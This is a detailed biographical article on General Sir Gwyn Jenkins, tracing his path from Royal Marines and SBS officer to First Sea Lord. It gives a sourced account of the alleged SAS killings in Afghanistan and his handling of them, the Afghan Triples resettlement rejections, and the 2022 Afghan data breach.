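# General Sir Gwyn Jenkins: career from Royal Marines officer to First Sea Lord

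## Early career in the Royal Marines, 1990 to 2010

General Sir Gwyn Jenkins is a Royal Marines officer who has been First Sea Lord, the professional head of Britain's Royal Navy, since 27 May 2025. He joined the Royal Marines, the country's commando infantry, in 1990, spent long stretches in special forces and in posts close to ministers, and is the first officer of his corps to lead the Navy. According to *Hugely significant*, a Forces News report on the appointment, he is the first non-sailor to take charge of the Navy in centuries. The post dates from 1689, under earlier names, and only naval officers had held it before him. In PoliticsHome's *The Royal Navy is in good hands under General Sir Gwyn Jenkins*, the Conservative peer Lord Sarfraz pointed out that a general now led Britain's Navy while an admiral, Sir Tony Radakin, led the armed forces as a whole.

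### The Royal Marines and the Naval Service

The Royal Marines do most of their fighting on land, but they belong to the Naval Service with the Royal Navy, not to the Army. The Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026) lists "Royal Navy/Royal Marines" as a single service, alongside the Army and the Royal Air Force. The UK Defence Journal, using the ministry's figures, reported that this combined service had 38,130 people on 1 January 2026, including reservists, compared with 108,620 in the Army. About 32,380 were regulars. Lord Sarfraz put the Royal Marines at about 5,500, which would make them roughly one in six of the Naval Service's full-time strength.

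As a young officer, Jenkins served with 42 Commando, a unit about the size of an infantry battalion. In Britain, "commando" means both a unit and a soldier, so each marine in 42 Commando is also a commando. Forces News traces the British usage to the coastal raiding units of the Second World War, which drew on the Army as well as the Royal Marines. After the war, the Army disbanded its commando units and the Royal Marines kept the role.

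The Royal Marines specialise in arriving by sea. They live and travel aboard the Navy's amphibious ships, so they can go ashore without a friendly government first lending them a port or a base. The Royal Navy stresses this in *Royal Marines*, its public introduction to the corps. Some of their armoured vehicles can travel through water. Part-time reservists have to pass the same Commando Course as the regulars. Forces News' *All The Gen On The Royal Marines* describes the corps as highly trained naval infantry, kept at very high readiness for war and disaster relief. Its main fighting formation is 3 Commando Brigade, which Jenkins later commanded.

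### What the First Sea Lord does

The First Sea Lord is responsible for the "fighting effectiveness, efficiency and morale" of the Naval Service, according to the government's official biography of the current holder, *General Sir Gwyn Jenkins KCB OBE RM*. He chairs the Navy Board, according to the Royal Navy's *Leadership* page. He also sits on the Defence Council, through which ministers and senior officers manage the armed forces. As a member of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, he advises the Chief of the Defence Staff, the most senior officer in the British forces, on maritime strategy.

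As First Sea Lord, Jenkins commands more than 30,000 people and more than 50 warships, nuclear submarines and support vessels, as well as the Fleet Air Arm's aircraft and the Royal Marines, according to the Royal Navy's *New First Sea Lord officially takes up role after ceremony* (2025).

As First Sea Lord, Jenkins answers to the Defence Secretary and the Chief of the Defence Staff. In *Defence Reform*, a statement to Parliament on 1 April 2025, the Ministry of Defence announced that the Chief of the Defence Staff would command the heads of the services for the first time since the role was created. Jenkins took over eight weeks later. Under the same reform, four officials hold the defence budgets, and the First Sea Lord is not one of them. The National Armaments Director, who runs procurement, receives the money for new equipment. The new Military Strategic Headquarters, under the Chief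 of the Defence Staff, receives the money for running and readying the fleet. Jenkins therefore took office with less authority than most of his predecessors had.

### The rank ladder

Royal Marines officers hold Army-style ranks although the corps is part of the Naval Service, so a general can command admirals. A table published with the *Armed Forces Act 2006* (2006) lists the equivalent ranks. The last column, added here, shows when Jenkins held each rank.

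| Royal Marines and Army | Royal Navy | Stars | Jenkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant colonel | Commander | none | After staff college in 2004, until the end of his 2009 command |
| Colonel | Captain | none | After that command |
| Brigadier | Commodore | one | After his two years in Downing Street, which began in 2012 |
| Major general | Rear admiral | two | From January 2019 |
| Lieutenant general | Vice admiral | three | Never |
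| General | Admiral | four | From August 2022 |

Officers and journalists often use the stars as shorthand for seniority across all the services. In Forces News's rough outline of the naval grades, a commodore may command a large shore establishment, a rear admiral is responsible for an entire capability, and a vice admiral works at the level of government and helps carry out defence policy. The rank of captain can confuse newcomers. A Royal Marines captain is a junior officer, equal to a naval lieutenant, while a Royal Navy captain ranks with a colonel and may command a large ship.

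Few Royal Marines reach four-star rank. General Sir Gordon Messenger did in 2016, when he became Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the second most senior officer in the forces. *General Sir Gordon Messenger*, a profile by the defence think tank RUSI, where he is a fellow, calls him the first Royal Marine to reach that rank for 50 years. Lord Sarfraz says he was the first since 1977, which is nearer 40. On either count, Jenkins was only the second in decades. Lord Sarfraz also argues that the corps produces a disproportionately high number of senior leaders, and credits its recruitment and training. That may be true of the middle ranks, but it is hard to reconcile with his own figure of two four-star officers in nearly half a century.

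### Commissioning to staff college, 1990 to 2004

The official account of Jenkins's first two decades in uniform is short and has three dates in it: 1990, 2004 and 2009.

Jenkins was commissioned in 1990, entering the Royal Marines directly as an officer. According to his official biography, he served as a junior officer in the Commando Logistics Regiment, which supplies and supports the commando brigade in the field, raced in cross-country skiing for the Royal Navy and Royal Marines, and went on operations in Northern Ireland with 42 Commando. Skiing is relevant to the corps, which specialises in cold-weather warfare and trains in Norway. In Northern Ireland, the Army and the Royal Marines were then supporting the police during the Troubles, the conflict over whether the territory should stay in the United Kingdom. The ministry has not published dates for any of these activities or details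 of what he did on the tour.

Jenkins completed a master's degree in defence studies in 2004 while on the Advanced Command and Staff Course at Shrivenham, in Oxfordshire. The course, which is close to a necessary step for ambitious officers, prepares mid-career officers from all the services for senior staff work and command.

The official biography leaves a gap of several years between Northern Ireland and Shrivenham. Forces News' *New Vice Chief of the Defence Staff appointed*, a report on Jenkins's 2022 promotion, follows that biography closely, at times almost word for word, but adds that he joined the special forces and commanded first a troop and then a squadron of the Special Boat Service (SBS) "on operations around the world". A troop is a small team and a squadron is made up of several troops, so he advanced through the unit's field commands rather than serving a single attachment.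 The report does not give the years or the countries.

### The Permanent Joint Headquarters

After Shrivenham, Jenkins worked as a lieutenant colonel at the Permanent Joint Headquarters (PJHQ) at Northwood, on the north-western edge of London. PJHQ plans and controls British military operations overseas that involve more than one service. When ministers decide to send a force abroad, PJHQ normally turns the decision into orders, follows the operation day by day and reports to the Ministry of Defence. In the years after 2004, it worked mainly on operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

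The official description of his job there is "overseeing global operations", but the commander at PJHQ is a three-star officer, the Chief of Joint Operations. As a lieutenant colonel, Jenkins would have been one of the staff officers who monitored and coordinated operations on that commander's behalf. The job was still useful to someone about to take a command of his own, because he could see how decisions made in London reached units in the field.

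PJHQ now sits under the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, an arrangement much newer than Jenkins's time at Northwood. The command is also responsible for intelligence, special forces and deployed medical units. The Ministry of Defence gave the command its present name in a statement to Parliament, *Defence Reform*, on 1 July 2025.

### The 2009 command

In 2009 Jenkins took up what the official biography calls "a Commanding Officer appointment", without naming the unit. The Royal Navy's *New head of the Royal Marines appointed* (2022) uses the same wording. The Navy's news story from when he became First Sea Lord omits the appointment and goes straight from PJHQ to Afghanistan.

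The unit Jenkins commanded was the SBS. Forces News, a broadcaster for the forces community, named it in its 2022 report of his promotion. BBC News' *Top general locked away evidence of SAS executions*, which reported the findings of the investigative programme Panorama, identified him as the SBS's commanding officer in March 2011. Lord Sarfraz, a political admirer, listed the same command among his qualifications. These sources had quite different reasons for mentioning it, nothing in the official accounts conflicts with them, and there is no good reason to doubt the identification.

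The SBS is the naval special forces unit, based at Poole in Dorset. It traces its history to a small boat section that the Army formed in 1940, and it took its present name in 1987. Its better-known counterpart, the Special Air Service (SAS), is an Army regiment. Both carry out raids, reconnaissance and counter-terrorism, and both went after Taliban leaders in Afghanistan. The SBS specialises in working from the sea, though much of its recent fighting has been far from any coast.

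The SAS and SBS both belong to UK Special Forces, a joint command led by the Director Special Forces. It also includes a reconnaissance regiment, a support group, signallers and an aviation wing. In 2009 Jenkins, a Royal Marine, commanded the SBS, a naval unit, but on special forces business he reported to the director. The commanding officer of the SAS held a parallel command, and Jenkins had no authority over SAS soldiers. A lieutenant colonel is not normally very senior in the armed forces, but UK Special Forces is small, and the BBC reporters judged that commanding the SBS made Jenkins one of its most senior officers.

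### Why the official biography has gaps

For decades, British governments have generally declined to comment on special forces, saying this protects the people who serve in them and the methods they use. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that comes from or relates to the special forces, so it gives the public no right to obtain a commanding officer's service record. The BBC reported that in earlier court proceedings about special forces in Afghanistan, the Ministry of Defence had also withheld the identities of the officers involved.

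Jenkins's biography omits his years as a troop and squadron commander. It dates his SBS command without naming the unit. For his later twelve months in Afghanistan, it gives the length of the tour and a medal but not his job title. It also says that he commanded "a tri-service organisation" as a major general. BBC News' *Top UK Special Forces general oversaw blocking of Afghan 'war-crime' witnesses* identifies him as head of all UK Special Forces in 2021 and 2022, which fits that description. Forces News, which had named the SBS twice, mentioned only a "tri-service HQ" for this post.

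Some official biographies of Royal Marines give more detail. *Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan KCB CBE* covers an officer who joined a year before Jenkins and preceded him as head of the corps. It names the divisional headquarters where Magowan was a plans officer and the operation that took him to Kabul, and it records his return to 42 Commando as second in command. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the gaps in Jenkins's record come from the kind of unit he served in more than from a general habit of brevity.

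These rules make him unusually hard to assess, but they are not evidence of wrongdoing, since they would apply to any officer with a similar career. The official announcement of his promotion, *Major General Gwyn Jenkins appointed new Vice Chief of the Defence Staff* (2022), quotes the Chief of the Defence Staff praising his "huge operational experience" but gives no details of where he gained it or how well he did. The public has to rely on journalists, court papers and the occasional friendly profile for information about his special forces service.

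Jenkins still commanded the SBS in March 2011, when one of his officers told him what SAS soldiers were allegedly doing in Afghanistan.

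## Afghanistan and the allegations of unlawful killings, 2011 to 2012

The officer had spoken to a member of the SAS who allegedly confessed that SAS units were killing unarmed people and prisoners on night raids. On these raids, British and Afghan special forces went to a family compound to capture a suspected Taliban fighter. Jenkins told the officer to record the conversation in a formal statement. In November 2023, BBC News published an account of what followed, quoting documents from the time. That account is still the main source for Jenkins's part in these events.

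The officer wrote that the SAS soldier had told him SAS units killed all "fighting-age" males on raids, whether or not they posed a threat. Special forces used the term for anyone they believed to be 15 or older. In one case, the soldier said, someone put a pillow over a person's head before killing them with a pistol. The soldier also implied that troops placed weapons near the bodies of unarmed Afghans and photographed them to make the killings look lawful. The statement was hearsay, but it was detailed, and military police could have checked parts of it against the photographs and the recovered weapons.

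### The memo to the Director Special Forces

Jenkins then wrote to his superior, General Jonathan Page, the Director Special Forces. He said he had known "for some time" of rumours that the SAS was executing suspected Taliban members, but that new information had made him "seriously concerned for the reputation" of UK Special Forces. He wrote that there appeared to be "an unofficial policy" of killing fighting-age men during raids, and that in some cases soldiers had killed people they had already restrained, then fabricated evidence of self-defence. He ended by saying he felt "most strongly that thorough investigation is warranted".

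Two days later, a senior member of Page's staff sent him a second memo. The staff officer wrote that several people in the SBS had heard similar accounts from SAS soldiers, and that Jenkins thought they were credible. The staff officer also favoured a deeper investigation, which might reassure everyone or, if the accounts were true, end the "criminal behaviour".

The Afghanistan inquiry has since published a memo to the director that sets out these concerns. The legal commentator David Allen Green dates it to 5 April 2011 and describes its author only as a field commander of a special forces unit. The BBC named Jenkins as the author. Prospect's *Why senior figures should be very worried* (2024) points out that the memo does not prove that anyone committed a war crime, but that senior officers can no longer say they had never heard of the concerns.

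### The restricted file

The day after he wrote to Page, Jenkins set up a "controlled-access security compartment", a classified file open to only a few special forces officers. It held the whistleblowers' testimony, under a title describing it as "anecdotal evidence" of extrajudicial killings by the SAS. According to the BBC, Jenkins locked the file in a safe.

According to the official paperwork, if the information spread, it could severely damage the reputation of UK Special Forces, harm any further investigation and disrupt current operations. The concern about an investigation suggests that someone still expected one. The concern about reputation is much harder to defend, because protecting an organisation's reputation does not justify keeping evidence of possible murders from the police.

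Colonel Robert Morris of the Royal Military Police told the High Court in 2020 that the restriction on the file had kept its evidence from the police for years. The police learned of the file about four years after Jenkins created it, when another special forces whistleblower told them. By then they were already investigating the raids. Their main investigation, Operation Northmoor, began in March 2014, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. Neither Jenkins, who had left special forces for Downing Street in 2012, nor the other officers who knew about the file had told the police.

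### Page's review of SAS tactics

Page responded to the memo by ordering a formal review of SAS tactics on night raids. An SAS major who had recently commanded a squadron in Afghanistan carried out the review. He interviewed members of the squadron under suspicion and finished in less than a week. The BBC understood that he visited none of the raid sites and spoke to no witnesses outside the military, and he appeared to accept the squadron's account. The commanding officer of the SAS unit responsible for the suspicious killings then signed off his report.

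This fell well short of the thorough investigation Jenkins had asked for. It was also a review of tactics, when the allegation was murder.

Headquarters already had evidence beyond hearsay. Court documents described in the BBC's *Did UK Special Forces execute unarmed civilians?* show that a special forces major had reviewed the official reports of killings between December 2010 and April 2011. He identified ten incidents with suspiciously similar accounts, in which soldiers shot a detained man after he unexpectedly grabbed a weapon while helping them search a building. In at least five incidents, the number of people killed exceeded the number of weapons recovered. In one raid, soldiers killed nine people and recovered three weapons.

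The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2* gives a senior headquarters officer's account of how the tactics review came about. N1466 is a cipher the inquiry uses to protect him as a special forces witness. He said that taking a detainee back inside was an established practice, because a local man could show soldiers where bombs might be hidden. It had caused no problems until early 2011, when detainees started dying during the searches. He accepted that there could sometimes be more people killed than weapons found for innocent reasons, such as heavy return fire into a building, but he was alarmed that it kept happening.

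According to *N1466 Witness Statement* (N1466, 2024), the major's findings were circulating at headquarters by late afternoon on 7 April 2011. By the following afternoon, the director had ordered a review of tactics and N1466 had drafted its terms of reference. N1466 felt "deeply uncomfortable" writing them because he did not believe the tactics were the problem.

### The Afghan command and the OBE

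Jenkins next took charge of the force he had written about. BBC News reported that he became head of all UK Special Forces in Afghanistan in April 2011, the month he created the file, but other accounts of his career give October 2011. The BBC's reporting centred on an SAS squadron that it linked to 54 suspicious deaths in six months. That squadron finished its tour in May 2011, so Jenkins commanded it only if he took over in April, and then only for the last weeks of its tour.

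The October date probably comes from a misreading of the announcement of his OBE, which he received for his service in Afghanistan. The Commando Veterans Archive's *JENKINS, Gwyn* traces the award to the 28 September 2012 issue of the government's official journal, The London Gazette (2012), which announced awards for "gallant and distinguished services in Afghanistan" between 1 October 2011 and 31 March 2012. Those dates apply to everyone on the list, including a staff sergeant in the Parachute Regiment and two junior Royal Marines, and don't show when any of them arrived. The military grouped its Afghanistan awards by half-year, and the previous list, published in the Gazette in March 2012, covered 1 April to 30 September 2011.

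His official biography, *First Sea Lord and Chief of Naval Staff*, gives the length of the tour as 12 months and the year of his return to Britain as 2012, but does not give a starting month. April is the better-supported date because it fits all of this evidence and is the month given by the BBC, the only one of these sources to give a month for the appointment. No official document confirms April, but the Gazette shows that he served in Afghanistan at some point between October 2011 and March 2012.

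### The duty to report

Section 113 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 requires a commanding officer to make sure the service police know when someone may have committed a serious offence. Prospect's *A failed military police investigation?* (2026) explains that the threshold is low. An allegation or circumstances that point to a possible crime are enough, even if the officer does not believe that a murder took place. BBC News reported that an officer who fails to make a referral can face prosecution.

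It is less clear whose crimes an officer has to report. In one article, BBC News wrote both that commanding officers must report any evidence that someone may have committed a war crime and that they must report suspicions about "their troops". The BBC's *SAS war crime evidence suppressed, inquiry hears* uses the narrower version, which covers people under the officer's command.

On the narrower version, the Act probably did not bind Jenkins when he received the statement in March 2011, because the suspects belonged to the SAS and not to his own unit. He had a written allegation of murder, so on the broader version he should have gone to the police at once.

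Page's position was different because, as director, he was above both units. N1466 believed that every officer in the suspects' chain of command, up to and including the director, had a responsibility to tell the police, even if those below had failed to. As a staff officer, N1466 was outside that chain, so he thought the decision was not his to make.

Headquarters also took legal advice. According to N1466, the headquarters lawyer seemed to accept on 7 April that the allegation would make a reasonable person think soldiers might have committed an offence. Yet the lawyer did not recommend telling the police and instead pointed to flaws in the search tactic. N1466 thought this made no sense, because if the soldiers' reports were not believable, the soldiers might be covering up unlawful killings, and changing the tactic would not fix that. Prospect reports that the director later signed a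 document agreeing with legal advice that the use of force had been lawful.

The case that Jenkins himself had a duty to report is much stronger for the period after he took over in Afghanistan. The SAS soldiers there served under him, and he arrived knowing of allegations he had already called credible. According to BBC News, suspected executions continued after his appointment, and officers in London began to tally suspicious incidents. Nobody in the special forces leadership, including Jenkins and Page, referred the matter to the military police.

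Even then, the legal answer is uncertain, because in military law "commanding officer" may mean the head of a soldier's own unit rather than the commander of all special forces in a country. The BBC did not report which raids Jenkins knew about during his year in charge, or what he did about them. No court has ruled on whether he broke the law.

### Two readings of his conduct

The favourable reading is that Jenkins raised the alarm. He took an officer's report seriously, got it in writing and bluntly told the director, Page, that SAS soldiers appeared to be killing prisoners. Page had the authority and the clearest duty to act. Jenkins also left a written record, which not everyone in his position would have done. Prospect reported in 2024 that the inquiry had heard evidence that people in the Ministry of Defence regretted that anyone had written down the memo's contents.

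The criticism of Jenkins is about what he did not do. He had heard rumours for some time before he wrote to Page, and he restricted access to the testimony the day after writing. He did not go to the police when the tactics review turned out to be so limited, or at any time during his year in Afghanistan. Even if the Act did not oblige him to report in the spring of 2011, he could have chosen to. N1466 had no command responsibility for the SAS, but he went to the head of the Army's military police in January 2015 and has said he regrets not doing so in 2011.

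Other officers have described why going to the police was difficult. N1466 thought it would damage his promotion prospects and isolate him in a close-knit community. A former chief of staff of UK Special Forces, known as N2252, told the inquiry that an investigation would have taken the SAS unit away from hunting the Taliban's bomb-makers, and that more British soldiers would have died or lost limbs as a result (Forces News, *Inquiry hears SAS war crime allegations not referred to RMP*). That danger was real, but the duty to report has little value if commanders can set it aside whenever their troops are fighting.

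There is no basis for assuming Jenkins shared any of these reasons. Neither he nor Page responded to the BBC's requests for comment. The documents the BBC quoted support the favourable reading of his actions in early April 2011, but they do much less to explain his conduct over the following year, when he no longer depended on someone else to act.

### The Afghanistan inquiry

The Ministry of Defence announced a statutory inquiry on 15 December 2022, according to its page *Independent inquiry into alleged unlawful activity by British armed forces*. Lord Justice Haddon-Cave is examining alleged unlawful activity by UK Special Forces on detention operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2013, and whether later investigations were adequate. The inquiry is not a court and cannot convict anyone. The Afghanistan Analysts Network (2025) reported that lawyers count at least 80 suspicious deaths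 from more than 30 operations, though the inquiry may not consider all of them.

The inquiry's released evidence shows that concern about the SAS went beyond one memo. One former senior officer told a closed hearing that the regiment had a "golden pass allowing them to get away with murder", according to the BBC's *SAS had golden pass to get away with murder, inquiry told*. He regretted not taking his concerns further up the chain of command in 2011. The Afghan special forces who worked with the SAS had angrily withdrawn their support in February 2011 over what they saw as unlawful killings, and British officers had to persuade them to return. Many of the British witnesses are anonymous, so outsiders cannot always tell how far their accounts overlap, and the number of accounts is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

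Some witnesses questioned the motives behind the allegations. N2252 said that a unit the inquiry calls UKSF3 was "not a disinterested party", because it resented changes to its role and had been making snide remarks about the unit under scrutiny. N1466 countered that people were using talk of rivalry to discredit the allegations. Rivalry might explain why some soldiers were quick to believe the allegations, but it would not explain the pattern the headquarters major found in the SAS's own reports.

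In October and November 2026, the inquiry held three weeks of public hearings on the military police investigations. Operation Northmoor had examined 675 allegations and closed in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable whom the inquiry asked to review Northmoor, called its closure "inappropriate and premature" in a preliminary report. At the hearings, a military police investigator alleged that senior officers had obstructed the investigation and prevented police from examining key evidence (Overton, 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*). Iain Overton writes for Action on Armed Violence, which has followed the inquiry closely.

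Most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached have refused to answer questions, according to Overton's *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (2026). That makes physical evidence more important, and investigators have found 10,000 photographs from the raids. The far-left World Socialist Web Site's *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (2026) reported in November that the inquiry's lead barrister had said released photographs might be evidence of war crimes. Forensic experts are comparing the photographs with the soldiers' written reports, according to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry update newsletter March 2026* (2026). The comparison could show whether the official accounts of individual deaths are credible.

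In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence admitted a "regrettable failure" after 97 million files were found (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits 'regrettable failure' after 97 million files found*). That figure covers all the files found and does not show how many concern the raids. Haddon-Cave called the emergence of new evidence "troubling and regrettable", and Barker (2026), in *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*, expected further delays and costs. The inquiry had already cost £58 million (Overton, 2026, *£58m and counting*).

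The ministry told BBC News in 2023 that it was fully committed to supporting the inquiry and that it would be inappropriate to comment on allegations within the inquiry's scope. It had earlier defended the police's conclusion that there was too little evidence to prosecute, although a defence minister accepted in December 2022 that Northmoor should have started sooner. As of December 2026, the inquiry has published no findings on whether SAS soldiers murdered anyone, or on whether Jenkins or any other officer should have gone to the police.

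## Downing Street and the senior defence posts, 2012 to 2025

Jenkins returned from Afghanistan in 2012 and became military assistant to the prime minister, David Cameron, at 10 Downing Street. Over the next 13 years he moved between military commands and jobs close to ministers, and rose from colonel to general. He led UK Special Forces in 2021 and 2022, and later became involved in two disputes over Britain's treatment of its Afghan allies because of that post.

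### Downing Street and the Cabinet Office

The military assistant is a serving officer in the prime minister's office who advises on military matters and keeps in touch with the Ministry of Defence. He commands nobody but sees the prime minister often. The job soon took Jenkins back to the war in Afghanistan, which he had just left. A photograph published by BBC News shows him walking with Cameron there in 2012.

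After two years he completed the Higher Command and Staff Course and became a brigadier. He then moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government business, as Deputy National Security Adviser for Conflict, Stability and Defence. His official biography, *General Sir Gwyn Jenkins KCB OBE RM*, describes this as a three-star civilian appointment, two grades above his military rank.

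The National Security Adviser is the prime minister's senior official on security and supports the National Security Council, where ministers settle foreign, defence and intelligence policy. As a deputy, Jenkins worked on defence and conflicts abroad. The biography does not mention any specific policies he worked on.

### From 3 Commando Brigade to special forces

In April 2017 Jenkins returned to the military to lead 3 Commando Brigade. He ran its exercises and oversaw its deployments around the world. It is the first command named in his official biography.

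He became a major general in January 2019 and joined the naval staff as Assistant Chief, responsible for policy. He was a Royal Marine who had spent much of his career in special forces, and this headquarters job gave him some experience of how the Navy's leadership worked.

Jenkins next led UK Special Forces, described in his official biography as a "tri-service organisation". As Director Special Forces, he had authority over the SBS, which he had once commanded, and the SAS, whose conduct he had reported to an earlier director in 2011.

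### The Triples and the special forces veto

The Triples were two Afghan commando units, CF 333 and ATF 444, nicknamed for the repeated digits in their names. UK Special Forces set up, trained and paid the units, which fought beside the SAS and SBS against Taliban leaders. That service put their members in grave danger when the Taliban took power in August 2021.

They could apply to move to Britain under the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP), which had opened in April 2021 for Afghans whose work with British forces put them at risk. The Ministry of Defence decided whether applicants were eligible, and the Home Office then decided whether they were suitable to settle in the country. AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of a parliamentary inquiry, points out that this gave the Ministry of Defence sensitive immigration casework, with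 which it had little experience.

UK Special Forces had a decisive say in the Triples' cases. According to the BBC's *Special forces blocked UK resettlement applications from elite Afghan troops*, from at least 2023 caseworkers sent them every Triples application that met a basic threshold. If special forces declined to sponsor an applicant, the ministry automatically treated that person as ineligible and sent a rejection letter. Civil servants wrote in internal emails that they could not challenge these refusals even when they thought the applicant had a strong case.

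During a "sprint" to clear a backlog in the summer of 2023, one special forces officer rejected all 1,585 applications the ministry referred to him. The number comes from files that the ministry disclosed in court, which the BBC described in *Special Forces officer blocked 1,585 Afghans from UK*.

#### The alleged conflict of interest

By then the Afghanistan inquiry was examining operations where the Triples had been present. The inquiry can compel people in Britain to testify, but not foreign nationals overseas. Special forces could therefore help decide whether potential witnesses to crimes they were accused of could enter Britain. One of the rejected Afghan officers had complained about SAS killings at the time and withdrawn his men from SAS operations in protest. The ministry also told the court that the officer who made the 1,585 rejections might have been connected to matters the inquiry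 was examining.

Johnny Mercer, then veterans minister, wrote to senior ministers in January 2024 that the arrangement was "deeply inappropriate". He said he had seen evidence that the Taliban had killed five former Triples after Britain rejected them.

The ministry told BBC News that there was no evidence it had tried to stop former Afghan troops from testifying, and that anyone could give evidence to the inquiry from anywhere in the world. It said it decided each application on its merits. One government investigation, Operation X, found no evidence of "hidden motives" and blamed the officer's "slack and unprofessional verification processes". The summary released in court gave no evidence for those conclusions.

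High Court judges also found serious failings. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), an MP read out findings that caseworkers and the special forces liaison officer had not seen relevant payment records, and that the officer refused applications when the relevant unit did not answer his enquiries. Holly Bancroft, who covered the case for The Independent, told the committee that nothing submitted to the court showed malicious intent, but that this did not rule it out. Whatever his intent, the officer had a conflict of interest and should not have been deciding whether possible witnesses against his own organisation could come to Britain.

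#### What Jenkins had to do with it

In May 2025, BBC News reported that Jenkins had appointed the officer who assessed the applications. A senior government source told the BBC that "everything would have gone through Gwyn Jenkins". Later that month, the ministry told the court that Jenkins had not appointed the officer or been involved with the applications.

The dates support Jenkins on the 1,585 rejections, because he left special forces in August 2022, about a year before the sprint. They do not show who appointed the officer or what happened to applications while Jenkins was still director. By October 2022, two months after he left, ministry officials were already worried about how special forces were handling Triples cases. One applicant was rejected despite sending photographs of himself serving alongside Jenkins, but BBC News did not say when, and it quoted no document in which Jenkins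 ordered a rejection.

The ministry's formal denial to the court carries less weight than it normally would. Its barrister also had to apologise because the ministry had earlier wrongly told the court that no special forces veto existed. The claim that Jenkins appointed the officer remains disputed.

#### The reversals

In February 2024 James Heappey, the armed forces minister, conceded that some of the decisions were "not robust" and announced a review of about 2,000 cases. The ministry later extended it and checked payment records that caseworkers had not used before. The review closed in March 2026, having assessed about 3,100 applications and overturned 884 decisions, according to Forces News' *First Sea Lord*. Heappey had told Parliament that the government lacked full employment and payment records for the Triples. He later told the Defence Committee it was a "source of huge regret"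 that officials had told him "the wrong thing".

In its July 2026 report, the Defence Committee concluded that the original refusals "could not be treated as reliable", according to EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*. The committee accepted the government's position that the evidence did not establish a formal veto, bias or a deliberate policy of exclusion, but found that the views of special forces had effectively decided the cases.

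In 2026 the committee's chair, Tan Dhesi, asked Jenkins whether he accepted any leadership responsibility. Jenkins replied that the changes to the process showed "we were a learning organisation". He did not say who had been responsible for the process before it changed.

### The February 2022 data breach

The second dispute concerns a spreadsheet that someone at the Ministry of Defence emailed to a trusted contact outside government in February 2022, while Jenkins was Director Special Forces. The email was meant to help check resettlement applications. The spreadsheet appeared to list about 150 people, but hidden data in it contained the details of thousands more. The ministry discovered the mistake only in August 2023, after someone posted part of the data in a Facebook group.

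The court's case summary, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), puts the number of applicants affected at more than 33,000. Civil Service World's *‘Serious departmental error’: MoD official's Afghan data breach revealed* (2025) gives 18,714. The figures may differ because the file had 33,000 records relating to almost 19,000 applicants, according to *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case* by ICLR, a law reporting organisation. The breach was said to have endangered up to 100,000 people, including relatives. The file also named MI6 officers and members of the SAS, according to ITV News' *Downing Street defends defence secretary after accusations he misled parliament* (2025).

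#### The super-injunction

The ministry feared that publicity would lead the Taliban to look for the list and kill people on it, so it asked for an ordinary injunction to forbid publication. On 1 September 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles instead granted a super-injunction, which also forbade people to reveal that the injunction existed. It applied to everyone.

Secrecy was also dangerous, because Afghans who did not know about the leak could not move house or change their phone numbers to protect themselves. It also prevented MPs and the public from questioning what the government did next. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, called this a "scrutiny vacuum". He kept the order in place at first, then ruled in May 2024 that it should end, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision that July.

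Meanwhile, ministers had created a secret relocation scheme, the Afghan Response Route, for people at high risk who did not qualify under ARAP. The ministry later put the scheme's cost at about £850 million, but the National Audit Office said it lacked the evidence to be confident in that estimate.

In 2025 Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who reviewed the policy for the government, concluded that the list would probably add little to the danger faced by the people on it, because so much other data about them was already available. Chamberlain lifted the super-injunction on 15 July, seven weeks after Jenkins became First Sea Lord.

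#### Jenkins's link to the breach

In January 2025, before the leak became public, The Times reported, with the ministry's approval, that a minister in the previous government had asked Jenkins about resigning over an unspecified national security incident. The paper's defence editor, Larisa Brown, later told the Defence Committee that the exchange took place in Cobra, the government's crisis meeting. The minister had asked whether Jenkins or Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then Chief of the Defence Staff, would resign. Jenkins replied that he would "certainly not", according to Bancroft (2025), in *Former minister ‘asked army chief to resign over national security incident’*.

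Press accounts disagree about Jenkins's responsibility. Bancroft wrote that the incident allegedly involved Royal Marines, but that Jenkins was understood not to have been in charge of them. In July 2025, after the super-injunction ended, The Daily Telegraph reported that the person who leaked the data was a Royal Marine under his command. Brown told MPs that a soldier had sent the list by mistake, twice in one month, while checking which Afghans had served with British troops. The ministry moved the soldier to other work.

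Other reports linked the breach to special forces' role in deciding Triples applications, according to Vibe 107.6's *MoD breach was foreseeable failure that left Afghans in danger, say MPs*. If the sender belonged to UK Special Forces, Jenkins was at the top of the sender's chain of command in February 2022. Forces News' *Afghan data breach* noted that the ministry had not publicly confirmed any special forces involvement by July 2026. The Defence Committee reached no conclusion about who sent the email.

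The committee called the breach a "foreseeable systemic failure" and blamed unsuitable tools, poor training and weak procedures. It found that no individual appeared to have been held accountable, and asked the ministry which senior official had been responsible for protecting the data (UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy, say MPs*). These findings point to the people who ran ARAP more than to a military commander, but they do not clear Jenkins, because the committee did not establish whose staff had sent the file.

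Jenkins told the committee in 2026 that he was "very happy to take responsibility if I'm found to be responsible". He said he had never considered resigning, because he did not believe the breach was his responsibility.

### Vice Chief of the Defence Staff

Jenkins became Vice Chief of the Defence Staff on 30 August 2022, six months after the breach and a year before the ministry discovered it. He went directly from major general to general.

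The Vice Chief is deputy to the Chief of the Defence Staff and helps run the armed forces from the Ministry of Defence. Much of the work involves plans, people and money across all three services, and the Vice Chief does not normally command operations. In this post, Jenkins again had regular contact with ministers. He also accompanied Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on a visit to Kyiv.

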